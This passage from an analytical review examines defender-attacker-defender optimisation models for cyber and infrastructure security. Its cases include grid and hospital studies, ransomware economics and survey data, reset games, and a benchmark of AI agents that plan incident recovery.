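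Duality fails if the recovery includes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to rebuild a server. Finding one bad attack then requires solving many difficult recovery problems. *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method* (2025) saves time by using bounds on the recovery cost to identify the next scenario to add to the list. In the same time, it solved considerably more and larger cases of a delivery-planning problem than two earlier methods.

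### Two ways to describe a listed attack

Once an attack is on the list, the master problem needs to know how much it would cost under every other defence. Benders decomposition, which dates from 1962, answers with a single inequality built from the dual prices. Suppose the repair team could restore any one server, and the attacker strikes A and B. The team restores A, and the firm loses 8. Protecting B would save 8, and so would protecting A, because the team could then restore B. With wA and wB equal to 1 for a protected server and 0 otherwise, the inequality is

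loss ≥ 8 − 8wA − 8wB.

If the firm could protect both, the right-hand side would be −8, even though its loss can't be negative. The inequality never overstates the loss, so it can't exclude the best defence, but a loose bound can increase the number of rounds needed.

Column-and-constraint generation, which Zeng and Zhao introduced in 2013, instead adds a complete copy of the recovery problem to the master problem for each listed attack. The master problem then represents exactly the loss from that attack under every defence. The name refers to the new variables (columns) and constraints in each copy. *Hydrogen Network Expansion Planning*, which uses Benders decomposition as a benchmark for a method of this type, describes Benders as row generation because Benders adds inequalities but no copies.

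Helfrich and Grass cite evidence that column-and-constraint generation is faster. But its master problem grows quickly. In their hospital study, with 62 hospitals, 58 types of treatment and about 120 days, one copy could need some 430,000 variables for the hospitals' own treatments, before counting transfers between hospitals.

*An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming* (2025) uses the same idea in a general solver. The solver tries an opening move, searches for a countermove that defeats it, and adds that countermove to the problem. It repeats this until it finds an opening move that no countermove defeats or proves that none exists. It handles yes-or-no questions, such as whether the firm can limit its loss to 5, and requires the attacker's options to be whole numbers.

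### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists classify problems by how their difficulty grows with size. Problems in the class NP may be hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. A defence is hard to check because this requires considering every attack on it and the best recovery from each. In *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem*, Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020) ask whether there is a defence such that, for every attack, there is a response that saves enough of the network. Each change between "there is" and "for every" moves a problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is the first level, and this question belongs to the third.

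*Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem* introduced a game in which a virus spreads through a network. The defender vaccinates some computers, for example by patching them. The attacker infects others, and the defender then protects some of those that the virus hasn't reached, for example by disconnecting them. If five computers are connected in a row and each move targets one computer, the defender should patch the middle one. Wherever the virus lands, she can then disconnect its one unpatched neighbour and lose a single computer. If she patches any other computer, she can lose two.

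In general, the game is much harder. Nabli and colleagues proved that it is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning as hard as any problem there, if computers can differ in value and in the cost of protecting or attacking them. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proves the same when every cost and value is 1. It also shows that a well-studied problem of defending an electricity grid is complete for the second level. The grid problem is easier because its last move, running the damaged grid, is a linear program.

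*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pattern is general. It takes 26 classic hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and adds one player who blocks some of the elements and another who protects some beforehand. The resulting three-move games are all complete for the third level, and each further move adds another level.

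Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues conclude that nobody can rewrite such games as one ordinary optimisation problem of manageable size, assuming that the levels of the hierarchy differ, as is generally believed. This is why the methods above work through a growing list. These results concern the worst cases and don't mean that every real network is difficult. Nabli and colleagues also warn that a game can be easy even if one part of it is hard. For example, if the defender has a large enough budget to vaccinate every computer, she doesn't need to solve the attacker's problem.

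The game is easier to solve without the recovery stage. *A decomposition approach for solving tri-level defender-attacker-defender problems* compares models with and without a restoration stage on the connected infrastructure networks of Shelby County, Tennessee, and finds that restoration adds a heavy computational burden. But in the three-server example, leaving out recovery would lead the firm to protect a server that it could have restored.

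### A power-grid test

Brown and colleagues solved the full three-level problem for a standard test grid with 48 connection points, 69 power lines and 66 generating units. The attacker could destroy four lines, and the defender could make eight lines immune. Unmet demand cost $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

| Defence | Cost per hour after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| Best choice of eight lines | $421,028 |
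| The four lines he would attack first, plus the best four others | $538,192 |

The best plan protects only two of the four lines that the worst attack on the undefended grid would hit. The attacker then hits four different lines, although two of the original four are still unprotected. A planner who protects all four original lines does almost 28% worse than the best plan, even if she chooses her other four protected lines as well as possible.

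The test shows why the natural rule of protecting whatever the attacker would hit first can fail. Lines matter in combination, so protecting some of them can make an attack on the rest much less damaging. Ranked lists of important assets have a similar weakness. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that would put a single bomb-disposal truck in the centre but would put two trucks at two other sites.

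The plan also depends on the assumption of four attacks. Brown and colleagues suggest solving the problem for a range of attack sizes, and Alderson and colleagues plot the results as a curve. Their undamaged railway could carry 163,000 tons. Four attacks cut this to about 50,000 tons with no protection, or to just over 80,000 if the defender had protected six sections of track. Seven attacks stopped all traffic on the unprotected railway. Such a curve helps a decision-maker who doesn't know how strong the attacker will be but knows how much loss would be intolerable.

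In 2006, Brown and colleagues could find the worst attack on a full-scale grid, but not the best defence.

### Sixty-two hospitals

Helfrich and Grass's model applies the three-level method to cyberattacks on public hospitals in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. It combines a model of intrusion with a model of hospital schedules.

The intrusion model is an attack graph. Its points are levels of access that the attacker could gain, such as control of a workstation, and its arrows are actions that lead from one level to another, such as tricking an employee. Each action takes a certain effort, which controls such as staff training and firewalls can increase. The attacker starts from one point and can branch out to several hospitals, as long as the total effort stays within his budget. The graph has 20,611 points and 144,158 arrows.

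An attacker who reaches certain points reduces a hospital's capacity for up to 14 days. If he disables the patient records, for instance, staff have to work on paper, and the hospital might manage only 90% of its usual treatments. When the authority reschedules treatments, it mainly tries to minimise the total delay and the number of treatments that miss their deadlines. It gives much less weight to how long the recovery takes and how bad the worst day is.

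The hospitals' treatment figures for 2023 are real, but Helfrich and Grass generated sample computer networks from public data on hospital IT, vulnerabilities and controls, because the attack graph requires details such as which machines trust each other. The authority could implement about 20% of all possible measures, and the attacker could carry out about 5% of all actions.

Solving the problem took five days on a computer with 16 cores. The best plan spends 71.7% of the budget on agreements to share capacity, 27.4% on reserve capacity and 0.9% on IT controls. It concentrates the agreements and reserves in and around cities. The worst attack on this plan strikes large urban hospitals and cuts capacity by up to 20% a day for two weeks.

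At its peak, the backlog reaches 32,243 treatments, or 17% of those scheduled up to then, and the hospitals need 76 days to clear it. Over the four months, 520 treatments miss their deadlines. The paper reports this as 0.32% of all treatments, but its delay figures imply about 1.65 million treatments in total, which would make it 0.03%. The hospitals use reserve capacity in the first two weeks and shared capacity over about two months.

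Five days per solution is too slow to test many assumptions, so Helfrich and Grass compared types of preparation on a smaller case with four hospitals.

| Preparation | Overall loss compared with no preparation | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 102 |
| Sharing agreements | 93% | 81 |
| IT controls | 86% | 102 |
| Sharing agreements and IT controls | 54% | 81 |
| Reserve capacity | 39% | 81 |
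| Reserve capacity and IT controls | 38% | 81 |
| Reserve capacity and sharing agreements | 37% | 54 |
| All three | 15% | 46 |

Sharing agreements and IT controls each achieve little alone, but together they cut the loss almost by half. This is probably because a hospital can lend capacity only if its own systems still work, and controls keep more hospitals working. Adding controls to a plan that already has agreements and reserves cuts the remaining loss from 37% to 15%. This is hard to reconcile with the best plan, which spends less than 1% of its money on controls, unless controls are very cheap in the model. Helfrich and Grass don't give the costs of the eight policies, so the table shows how the measures combine but not which is the best value.

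The worst attack in the five-day calculation is also approximate. Modelling the recovery time requires yes-or-no variables, which rule out duality. Helfrich and Grass therefore search for the worst attack as if the backlog would never clear within the four months, which makes the recovery time a constant. This should do little harm, because a day of recovery time has a weight of only 0.01 in the objective.

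### Solving the attacks first

A planner who solves the whole problem at once has to start again whenever the budget, the demand or the layout of the network changes. In *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025) instead first rank the most damaging attacks on the undefended grid, then choose the protection that blocks as many of them as possible, starting with the most damaging.

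For the three servers, the losses after recovery are 13 for an attack on B and C, 8 for A and B, and 5 for A and C. Protecting B blocks the two most damaging attacks. Protecting C blocks the attack that causes a loss of 13 but not the one that causes 8, and protecting A doesn't block the attack that causes 13. The method therefore correctly chooses B, which leaves a worst loss of 5.

Tönges and colleagues used five test grids with between 9 and 120 connection points. In these grids, an attacker can cut power lines or transformers physically, or use a cyberattack to disconnect generators that operators control remotely. For each configuration, Tönges and colleagues listed between 216 and 526 attacks on up to four components, and they let the defender protect between one and five components.

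In grids that draw power from a larger network, transformers mattered most, and protecting one component cut the worst remaining loss of supply by about half. Grids with more alternative routes needed more protection. In the smallest grid, protecting two components reduced the worst loss by about 40%. As in Brown and colleagues' truck example, the best single component to protect wasn't always in the best larger set.

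Choosing the protection took about a second or less on a laptop. This isn't comparable with the five days for the hospitals, because the lists of attacks already existed and the grids are much smaller. The main advantage is that a planner can reuse the lists, for example by combining those for a windy night and a winter evening to find one protection plan that suits both. She can also see which attacks the plan blocks. The result depends on the quality of the lists, though, and Tönges and colleagues note that a more accurate model of electricity flow can produce different worst attacks and greater damage.

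### What the zero-sum assumption buys

The list method relies on the two sides having opposite aims. It judges each defence by the most damaging attack on the list, because a hostile attacker will use whichever attack does the most damage. An attacker with other aims may never choose that attack, so the master problem could overstate the loss, and its answer would no longer be a lower bound. Duality also requires opposite aims, since the attacker's problem and the recovery problem can be merged only if the attacker maximises the same loss that recovery minimises.

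The assumption also means that the defender needs to know only what the attacker could do, not what he wants. If the firm protects server B, it is guaranteed to lose no more than 5, whatever the attacker is trying to achieve. Even a third strike wouldn't raise this limit, because only A and C are open to attack. The guarantee fails if the protection doesn't work or the firm can't restore A.

The plan with the best guarantee may not be the best plan against a particular attacker. Suppose the attacker rents out the computers he hijacks. Servers A, B and C would earn him 6, 3 and 9, and each attack costs him 4, so he never attacks B. The zero-sum plan spends the firm's whole budget on protecting B. The attacker then takes A and C, and the firm restores A and loses 5. If the firm protects C instead, he takes only A, and the firm restores it and loses nothing.

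The zero-sum assumption leads to worse choices when the defender could deter the attacker. It implies an attacker who wants only to cause damage and so never stays away, which leaves deterrence out of the model. The ransomware firm would then choose hardening over the cheaper backups that keep the extortionist away.

For the hospitals, the assumption that an attacker coordinates its attacks to cause the greatest disruption suits a hostile state, and Helfrich and Grass mention geopolitical tension as a reason for their study. But a ransomware gang that attacks hospitals that have left a known flaw unpatched won't coordinate its attacks this way, and the authority might then do better to spend more on IT controls and less on reserves in cities.

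Alderson and colleagues defend worst-case planning by arguing that nobody can validate a probability distribution for a deliberate attack, and that a resilient system has to cope with every event the planner considers, not just the likely ones. They accept that accidents and storms have usable probabilities, and that the parts of a system that look most critical often differ between probabilistic and worst-case models. They consider how to combine the two approaches an open question.

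It is possible to keep the list method and give each side its own payoffs, but the search becomes more complicated. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) does this for a defender who randomises among configurations of her defences. The method fixes one attack a* and finds the best mix of the configurations considered so far that still leaves a* as the attacker's best choice. It then looks for a new configuration z with a high value of

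UD(z, a*) + the sum over other attacks a′ of η(a′) × [UA(z, a*) − UA(z, a′)].

The first term is the defender's payoff if she uses z and he chooses a*. The rest increases as z makes a* more attractive to him than the alternatives, and the weights η measure how much each alternative tempts him. To use this in a three-move game, an analyst would first have to work out the best recovery for each pair of z and a, because the payoffs depend only on those two choices. She would also need the attacker's payoffs, UA, which are not needed in the zero-sum model.

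## Do real intrusions follow the three moves?

In the game, the attacker studies the defences, makes one decision and leaves the defender with damage that she can see and repair. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of this model, which fits ransomware better than espionage.

Much of that evidence comes from companies that sell security. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 but doesn't give the number of cases. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, sells help to organisations that have found an intruder. Its figures therefore leave out intrusions that nobody noticed and firms that attackers considered but decided not to attack.

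### What the attacker sees

Many ransomware gangs know little about a victim before they have access. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the gang used access that an earlier intruder had gained, double the share in 2024. These earlier intruders infect many organisations at once, for example through malicious advertisements, and pass the access on. The median time from first entry to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for anyone to check whether the victim has backups.

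Once inside, the attacker can learn much more. Mandiant describes gangs that find where a victim stores its backups, collect the encryption settings and then delete the backups. The attacker's single move in the game is therefore two decisions, whether to break in and what to do once inside, and he sees the recovery capacity only after making the first.

We can split the attack in the ransomware example the same way. Suppose breaking in costs the attacker 2 (in thousands of euros) and encrypting the files costs 8. If 5% of firms have no backups, trying every firm is barely worthwhile, because he expects to earn 0.8 × 0.05 × (60 − 8) − 2 = 0.08. Once inside, he encrypts files only at firms that would pay. Backups no longer deter him from breaking in, but they still save the firm from a ransom demand.

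This protection disappears if the attacker can destroy the backups. Suppose that searching for them costs him another 2 and succeeds with probability r. Once he is inside, continuing is worthwhile if 60r is more than 10, or r is more than one in six. If r is one half, a firm with backups expects to lose 15 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70) = 63, which is more than the 56 it would expect to lose with no protection.

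Mandiant doesn't measure how often a visible control turns an attacker away, but its data suggest that attackers change their methods in response to defences. Email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by telephone rose to 11%. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a Mandiant vice president (Kutscher, 2026), attributes the change to better automatic email controls.

Sometimes the attacker moves before the defender can. Kutscher reports that the mean time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw was an estimated −7 days, so on average attacks began a week before the patch. When a flaw is attacked before a patch exists, patching is part of the recovery because the defender had no patch to install beforehand.

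### Whether the defender knows

Mandiant's median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It also recorded who noticed first.

| Who first noticed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker announced it | 14% | 44% |

A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to collect a ransom, so the defender learns of the attack before her last move. Spies have no such reason to reveal themselves. The median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days, as did the median case involving North Korean IT workers. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor into network equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

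Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so if they discover an intrusion after that, they can't tell how the intruder got in or what he took. Mandiant warns that they may have to assume, and disclose, the worst possible theft. Long-term logs therefore help a defender recover, because a defender who can't tell a small theft from a large one has to respond to both in the same way.

### Whether she can still recover

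Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. Their organisations had 100 to 5,000 employees and had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. Sophos sells security products. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) compares the results with earlier surveys. The last column below is the sum of the first two minus 100%.

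| Survey | Restored from backups | Paid to restore | Did both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| 2025 | 54% | 49% | 3% |
| 2026 | 66% | 48% | 14% |

The ransomware example treats paying and restoring as alternatives, but at least one victim in seven did both in 2026. Some may have paid for files that their backups had missed. (The payment rate is about twice Coveware's, so the two companies are clearly looking at different victims.)

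National results vary too much to show a trend. According to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), 78% of British victims used backups, compared with 39% a year earlier. A small sample seems a more likely explanation than backup use actually doubling in one year.

These figures don't include the chance that an intruder destroys the backups, which the ransomware firm most needs to know. Mandiant describes intruders doing this but doesn't report how often, and the 34% of victims who didn't restore from backups in 2026 may include firms that never had any.

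Recovery also takes time and money. SC Media's *Ransomware report* summarises Sophos's 2025 survey of 3,400 people, in which 53% of victims had fully recovered within a week, up from 35% the year before. In the 2026 survey, the median ransom payment fell from $1 million to $769,000, but the average recovery bill rose. British victims spent a mean of $1.49 million on recovery, excluding ransoms.

Restoring systems does not undo the theft of data. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a software supplier, steal its access keys and use them to copy data from its customers. The customers may have nothing to restore, and much of their loss is determined before they act.

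### Resetting on a schedule

A defender who can't tell when an attack has happened can't choose a recovery action to suit it. FlipIt, a game introduced by Marten van Dijk and colleagues, models this case. Two players compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any time, though each move reduces that player's payoff, and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. There is no last move to reason backwards from, so each player chooses when to move. The defender's best policy may be to reset the system at regular intervals, even if nothing seems wrong.

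Chen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Propagation Modeling in Cyber Physical Systems*, applies a related game to power grids, in which the attacker needs a random amount of time to break in. In one of Chen's simulations he needs 30 days on average, and the defender resets every 90 days. If he starts again immediately after each reset, he controls the system for this share of the time:

1 − (30/90) × (1 − e^(−90/30)) = 0.68.

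Weekly resets would cut that to 0.11. A quarterly password change is therefore weak protection against an attacker who needs a month.

In *FlipLeakage*, Farhang and Grossklags also let the attacker gain information while he is still breaking in, and have a reset remove only part of his foothold. He keeps a random fraction of it, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. He sees the defender's resets, but she sees none of his moves.

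The table applies their payoff formulas to an attacker who needs 3.3 units of time on average to take over the whole system. A fully secure system is worth 1 per unit of time to the defender. The value kept is this value minus the attacker's gains and the cost of the resets.

| Cost of a reset | Best interval, partial clean-up | Value kept | Best interval, complete clean-up | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
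| 0.2 | 0.9 | 37% | 1.0 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.7 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 6% | 2.9 | 18% |
| 1.0 | Never reset | 0 | 4.3 | 10% |

Partial clean-up hardly changes how often she should reset, but it lowers the value of doing so. At a cost of 1.0 she should give up on a system that would be worth defending if resets worked completely. (Farhang and Grossklags have her give up at 0.7 already. Their equation for the best interval doesn't quite match their payoff formulas, which the table uses.)

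If the defender's resets make attacking unprofitable, the attacker stays away. She then has no reason to keep resetting, and once she stops, he returns. Farhang and Grossklags prove that in this case the game has no equilibrium without randomisation. A defender who could commit to a reset schedule might avoid the problem.

### Acting on suspicion

Most defenders have some evidence, such as alerts that may be false. In a partially observed game, the defender's choice depends on her belief about what has happened, which she updates with each new observation.

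Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder enters the ransomware firm's network in a given week. Its monitoring raises an alert in 90% of the weeks with an intrusion and 5% of the weeks without one. After an alert, the chance that someone is inside is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%.

If ignoring an intruder would cost the firm 70 and cleaning up would cost 5, the firm should act whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 5/70, or about 7%. It should therefore respond to every alert, even though 85% of them are false. If the monitoring raised false alerts in 15% of quiet weeks, the chance would be under 6%, and the firm should ignore them. Mandiant advises organisations to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, because a ransomware gang may be about to take over the intruder's access. That advice is sound if the alerts are accurate enough and checking them costs little.

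*Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (Khakpour and Parker, 2022) models an attacker who sees everything and a defender who misses some of the attacker's actions. Their software builds a map of possible attacks from a scan of the network. An analyst can then ask, for example, whether the defender can keep the chance of a compromise below 10% whatever the attacker does.

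Khakpour and Parker know of no practical tool that solves such games directly. They convert the game into one in which both sides see everything, and prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting defence also works in the original game. They tested the method on a real network.

### More than three moves

In *A Supervisory Control Approach to Dynamic Cyber-Security* (Rasouli, Miehling and Teneketzis, 2014), the defender and attacker take turns indefinitely. Each computer is in one of four conditions, ranging from normal to compromised enough for the attacker to use it against the others. On each turn the defender waits, inspects one computer or wipes one clean. She sees attacks that pass from one computer to another, but not those within a single computer.

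She keeps a list, S, of all the conditions the network could be in. Rasouli and colleagues assume that the worst of them is true and solve

V(S) = min over d of max over Z in S of [ C(Z) + K(d) + 0.9 × max V(S′) ].

Here d is her action and K(d) is the cost of that action. Z is a possible condition of the network, C(Z) is the cost of that condition, and S′ is a list she might have on the next turn. The factor 0.9 makes later costs count for less. Since there is no last move, the computer starts with a guess for V and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

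When the penalty for wiping a computer is low, the defender should wipe on suspicion in most situations. As the penalty rises, she should inspect first or wait. In the example with two computers, the penalty for wiping ranges from 3 to 30, and a thoroughly compromised computer carries a penalty of 8 per turn. When the wiping penalty reaches about 20, she stops wiping if both computers might be thoroughly compromised, because the attacker would soon retake whichever one she cleaned. In the other situations she keeps wiping until the penalty reaches about 25. A three-move game leaves out this reason for early recovery, because the attacker never gets to strike again.

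Under the policy, the defender sometimes keeps inspecting even when wiping is too expensive ever to use. This is probably an effect of the worst-case rule, since inspection can rule out the worst conditions on her list even though it can't improve a network she will never repair.

The number of possible lists grows quickly, from 87 with two computers to 1,423 with three, so the method can show what a good policy looks like but can't run a company's network.

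### A nursing home

Rajala's master's thesis at Aalto University, *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* (2026), applies the three-move game to ransomware at a nursing home. The home can add a second login check, choose among three levels of intrusion detection, buy backups that nobody can alter, and take one of two insurance policies or neither, which gives 36 portfolios. After a successful attack, it pays the ransom, accepts the loss or hires a crisis team.

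In the model, the attacker knows what an outsider could plausibly see, which is the login check and the level of detection. The backups and insurance are hidden from him, so he estimates the chance of recovery from a Sophos survey in which 54% of victims had used backups. His estimate is therefore about the same whatever the home has bought.

The best portfolio combines the login check, the backups, the lowest level of detection and a policy that refunds 80% of a ransom. It costs €7,500. Paying the ransom is the cheapest last move with all 24 insured portfolios.

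Deterrence is very difficult under Rajala's figures. An attack costs about €5,000 and the average ransom is about €1.1 million, so the attacker needs less than a 0.5% chance of being paid to break even. Under the best portfolio, he gets past the login check 10% of the time, avoids detection 80% of the time and defeats the backups 20% of the time, which gives him a 1.6% chance of being paid. He would attack even if he could see the backups. He is much easier to deter in the ransomware example, where an attack costs a sixth of the ransom.

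The insurance looks attractive partly because it is very cheap. If the attacker strikes once a year, the insurer expects to refund about €14,000 for a premium of €2,000. At a premium of €14,000, the home would have lower average costs if it skipped insurance and bought the middle level of detection for €3,000. Attackers in this model also can't see the policy, so it doesn't attract them, but real gangs may find the insurance documents once they are inside.

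Rajala assumed the probabilities and prices because data were lacking. The best portfolio stayed mostly the same until the chance of passing the login check rose from 10% to 28%, but the leading portfolios were so close that simulation error sometimes changed their order. In the model, the attacker makes only one decision, before he enters. Rajala suggests adding choices during the attack, so that the attacker could look for the backups.

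### Restarting a factory

The model treats restoring as a single action with a known cost. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026), a review of ransomware recovery in manufacturing, describes why this assumption can fail. It identifies nine ways in which recovery fails. For example, a backup may contain the intruder's software, or the system that checks logins may no longer be trustworthy. A factory may restore its servers and still be unable to schedule work, release products or reconnect machines safely. The review does not measure how often each problem occurs. It retained 797 sources, but a single author did the coding and could not read all of them in full.

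Chiu recommends aiming first for the smallest set of trusted systems, data, people and suppliers that allows safe production. In the game, the chance of recovery therefore depends on several systems at once. Suppose the firm hit by ransomware can restore each system from backup with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and needs all of them to work.

| Systems needed | Chance that all of them work | What happens |
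|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | The firm would restore, and the attacker stays away |
| 3 | 73% | The firm would try to restore, but attacks still pay |
| 4 | 66% | The firm pays at once |

The table uses the 71% and 79% thresholds from the earlier discussion of unreliable backups. The same backups may therefore deter an attack if a firm can resume business with two systems instead of four. Chiu proposes the idea as a planning goal and has not tested it in a factory.

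### AI agents that plan the recovery

*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) tested AI agents that carry out the last move, recovery. One language model reads the security alerts and infers what the attacker did. An emulated copy of the network replays that attack, and the model revises its account once if the effects don't match. A planner then decides which machine to recover first. For each machine, a second model proposes recovery actions and a third writes the commands, which are checked by running them on the copy.

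Gao and colleagues used a test network of about 33 components and three attacks of increasing difficulty. They compared their system with three general-purpose models, of which GPT-5.5 was the fastest overall. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the time per attempt divided by the success rate.

| Attack | System | Success rate | Minutes per attempt | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
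| Novice | Gao and colleagues | 90% | 81 | 89 |
| Novice | GPT-5.5 | 72% | 30 | 41 |
| Experienced | Gao and colleagues | 88% | 105 | 120 |
| Experienced | GPT-5.5 | 66% | 74 | 112 |
| Expert | Gao and colleagues | 86% | 109 | 127 |
| Expert | GPT-5.5 | 59% | 80 | 135 |

Gao and colleagues stress that their system runs its recovery commands fastest, but this saves only seconds, while its planning takes about half an hour to an hour longer. If the defender can repeat a failed attempt with the same chance of success, their system is quicker overall only against the hardest attack. The case for it is stronger if a failed recovery does damage.

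The system inferred only half of the novice attacker's actions, yet it recovered from that attack most often. Good recovery may therefore not require knowing every action the attacker took.

The paper doesn't state how many recovery attempts the success rates are based on, and all the attempts took place in the emulated network. The attacker followed a fixed script, so the test covers the third move but not how an attacker would respond to faster recovery.

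Mandiant found that attackers also use AI to research targets, deceive staff and write malware, but judged that AI was not the direct cause of breaches in 2025. Mandiant attributes the shorter hand-off to closer cooperation between criminal groups.

### Tests against outcomes

No published study appears to have tested a three-move recommendation against what later happened to organisations that followed it. Rajala's nursing home study and the German hospital study both measure success inside their own models. Gao and colleagues measure real recovery commands, but against an attacker who makes no choices.

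Insurers could run a better test, since they know which controls their customers have and which attacks lead to claims. They would have to count break-ins separately from ransom demands. If attackers discover backups only after they get in, firms with well-protected backups should have about as many break-ins as other firms, but fewer of those break-ins should end in encryption.
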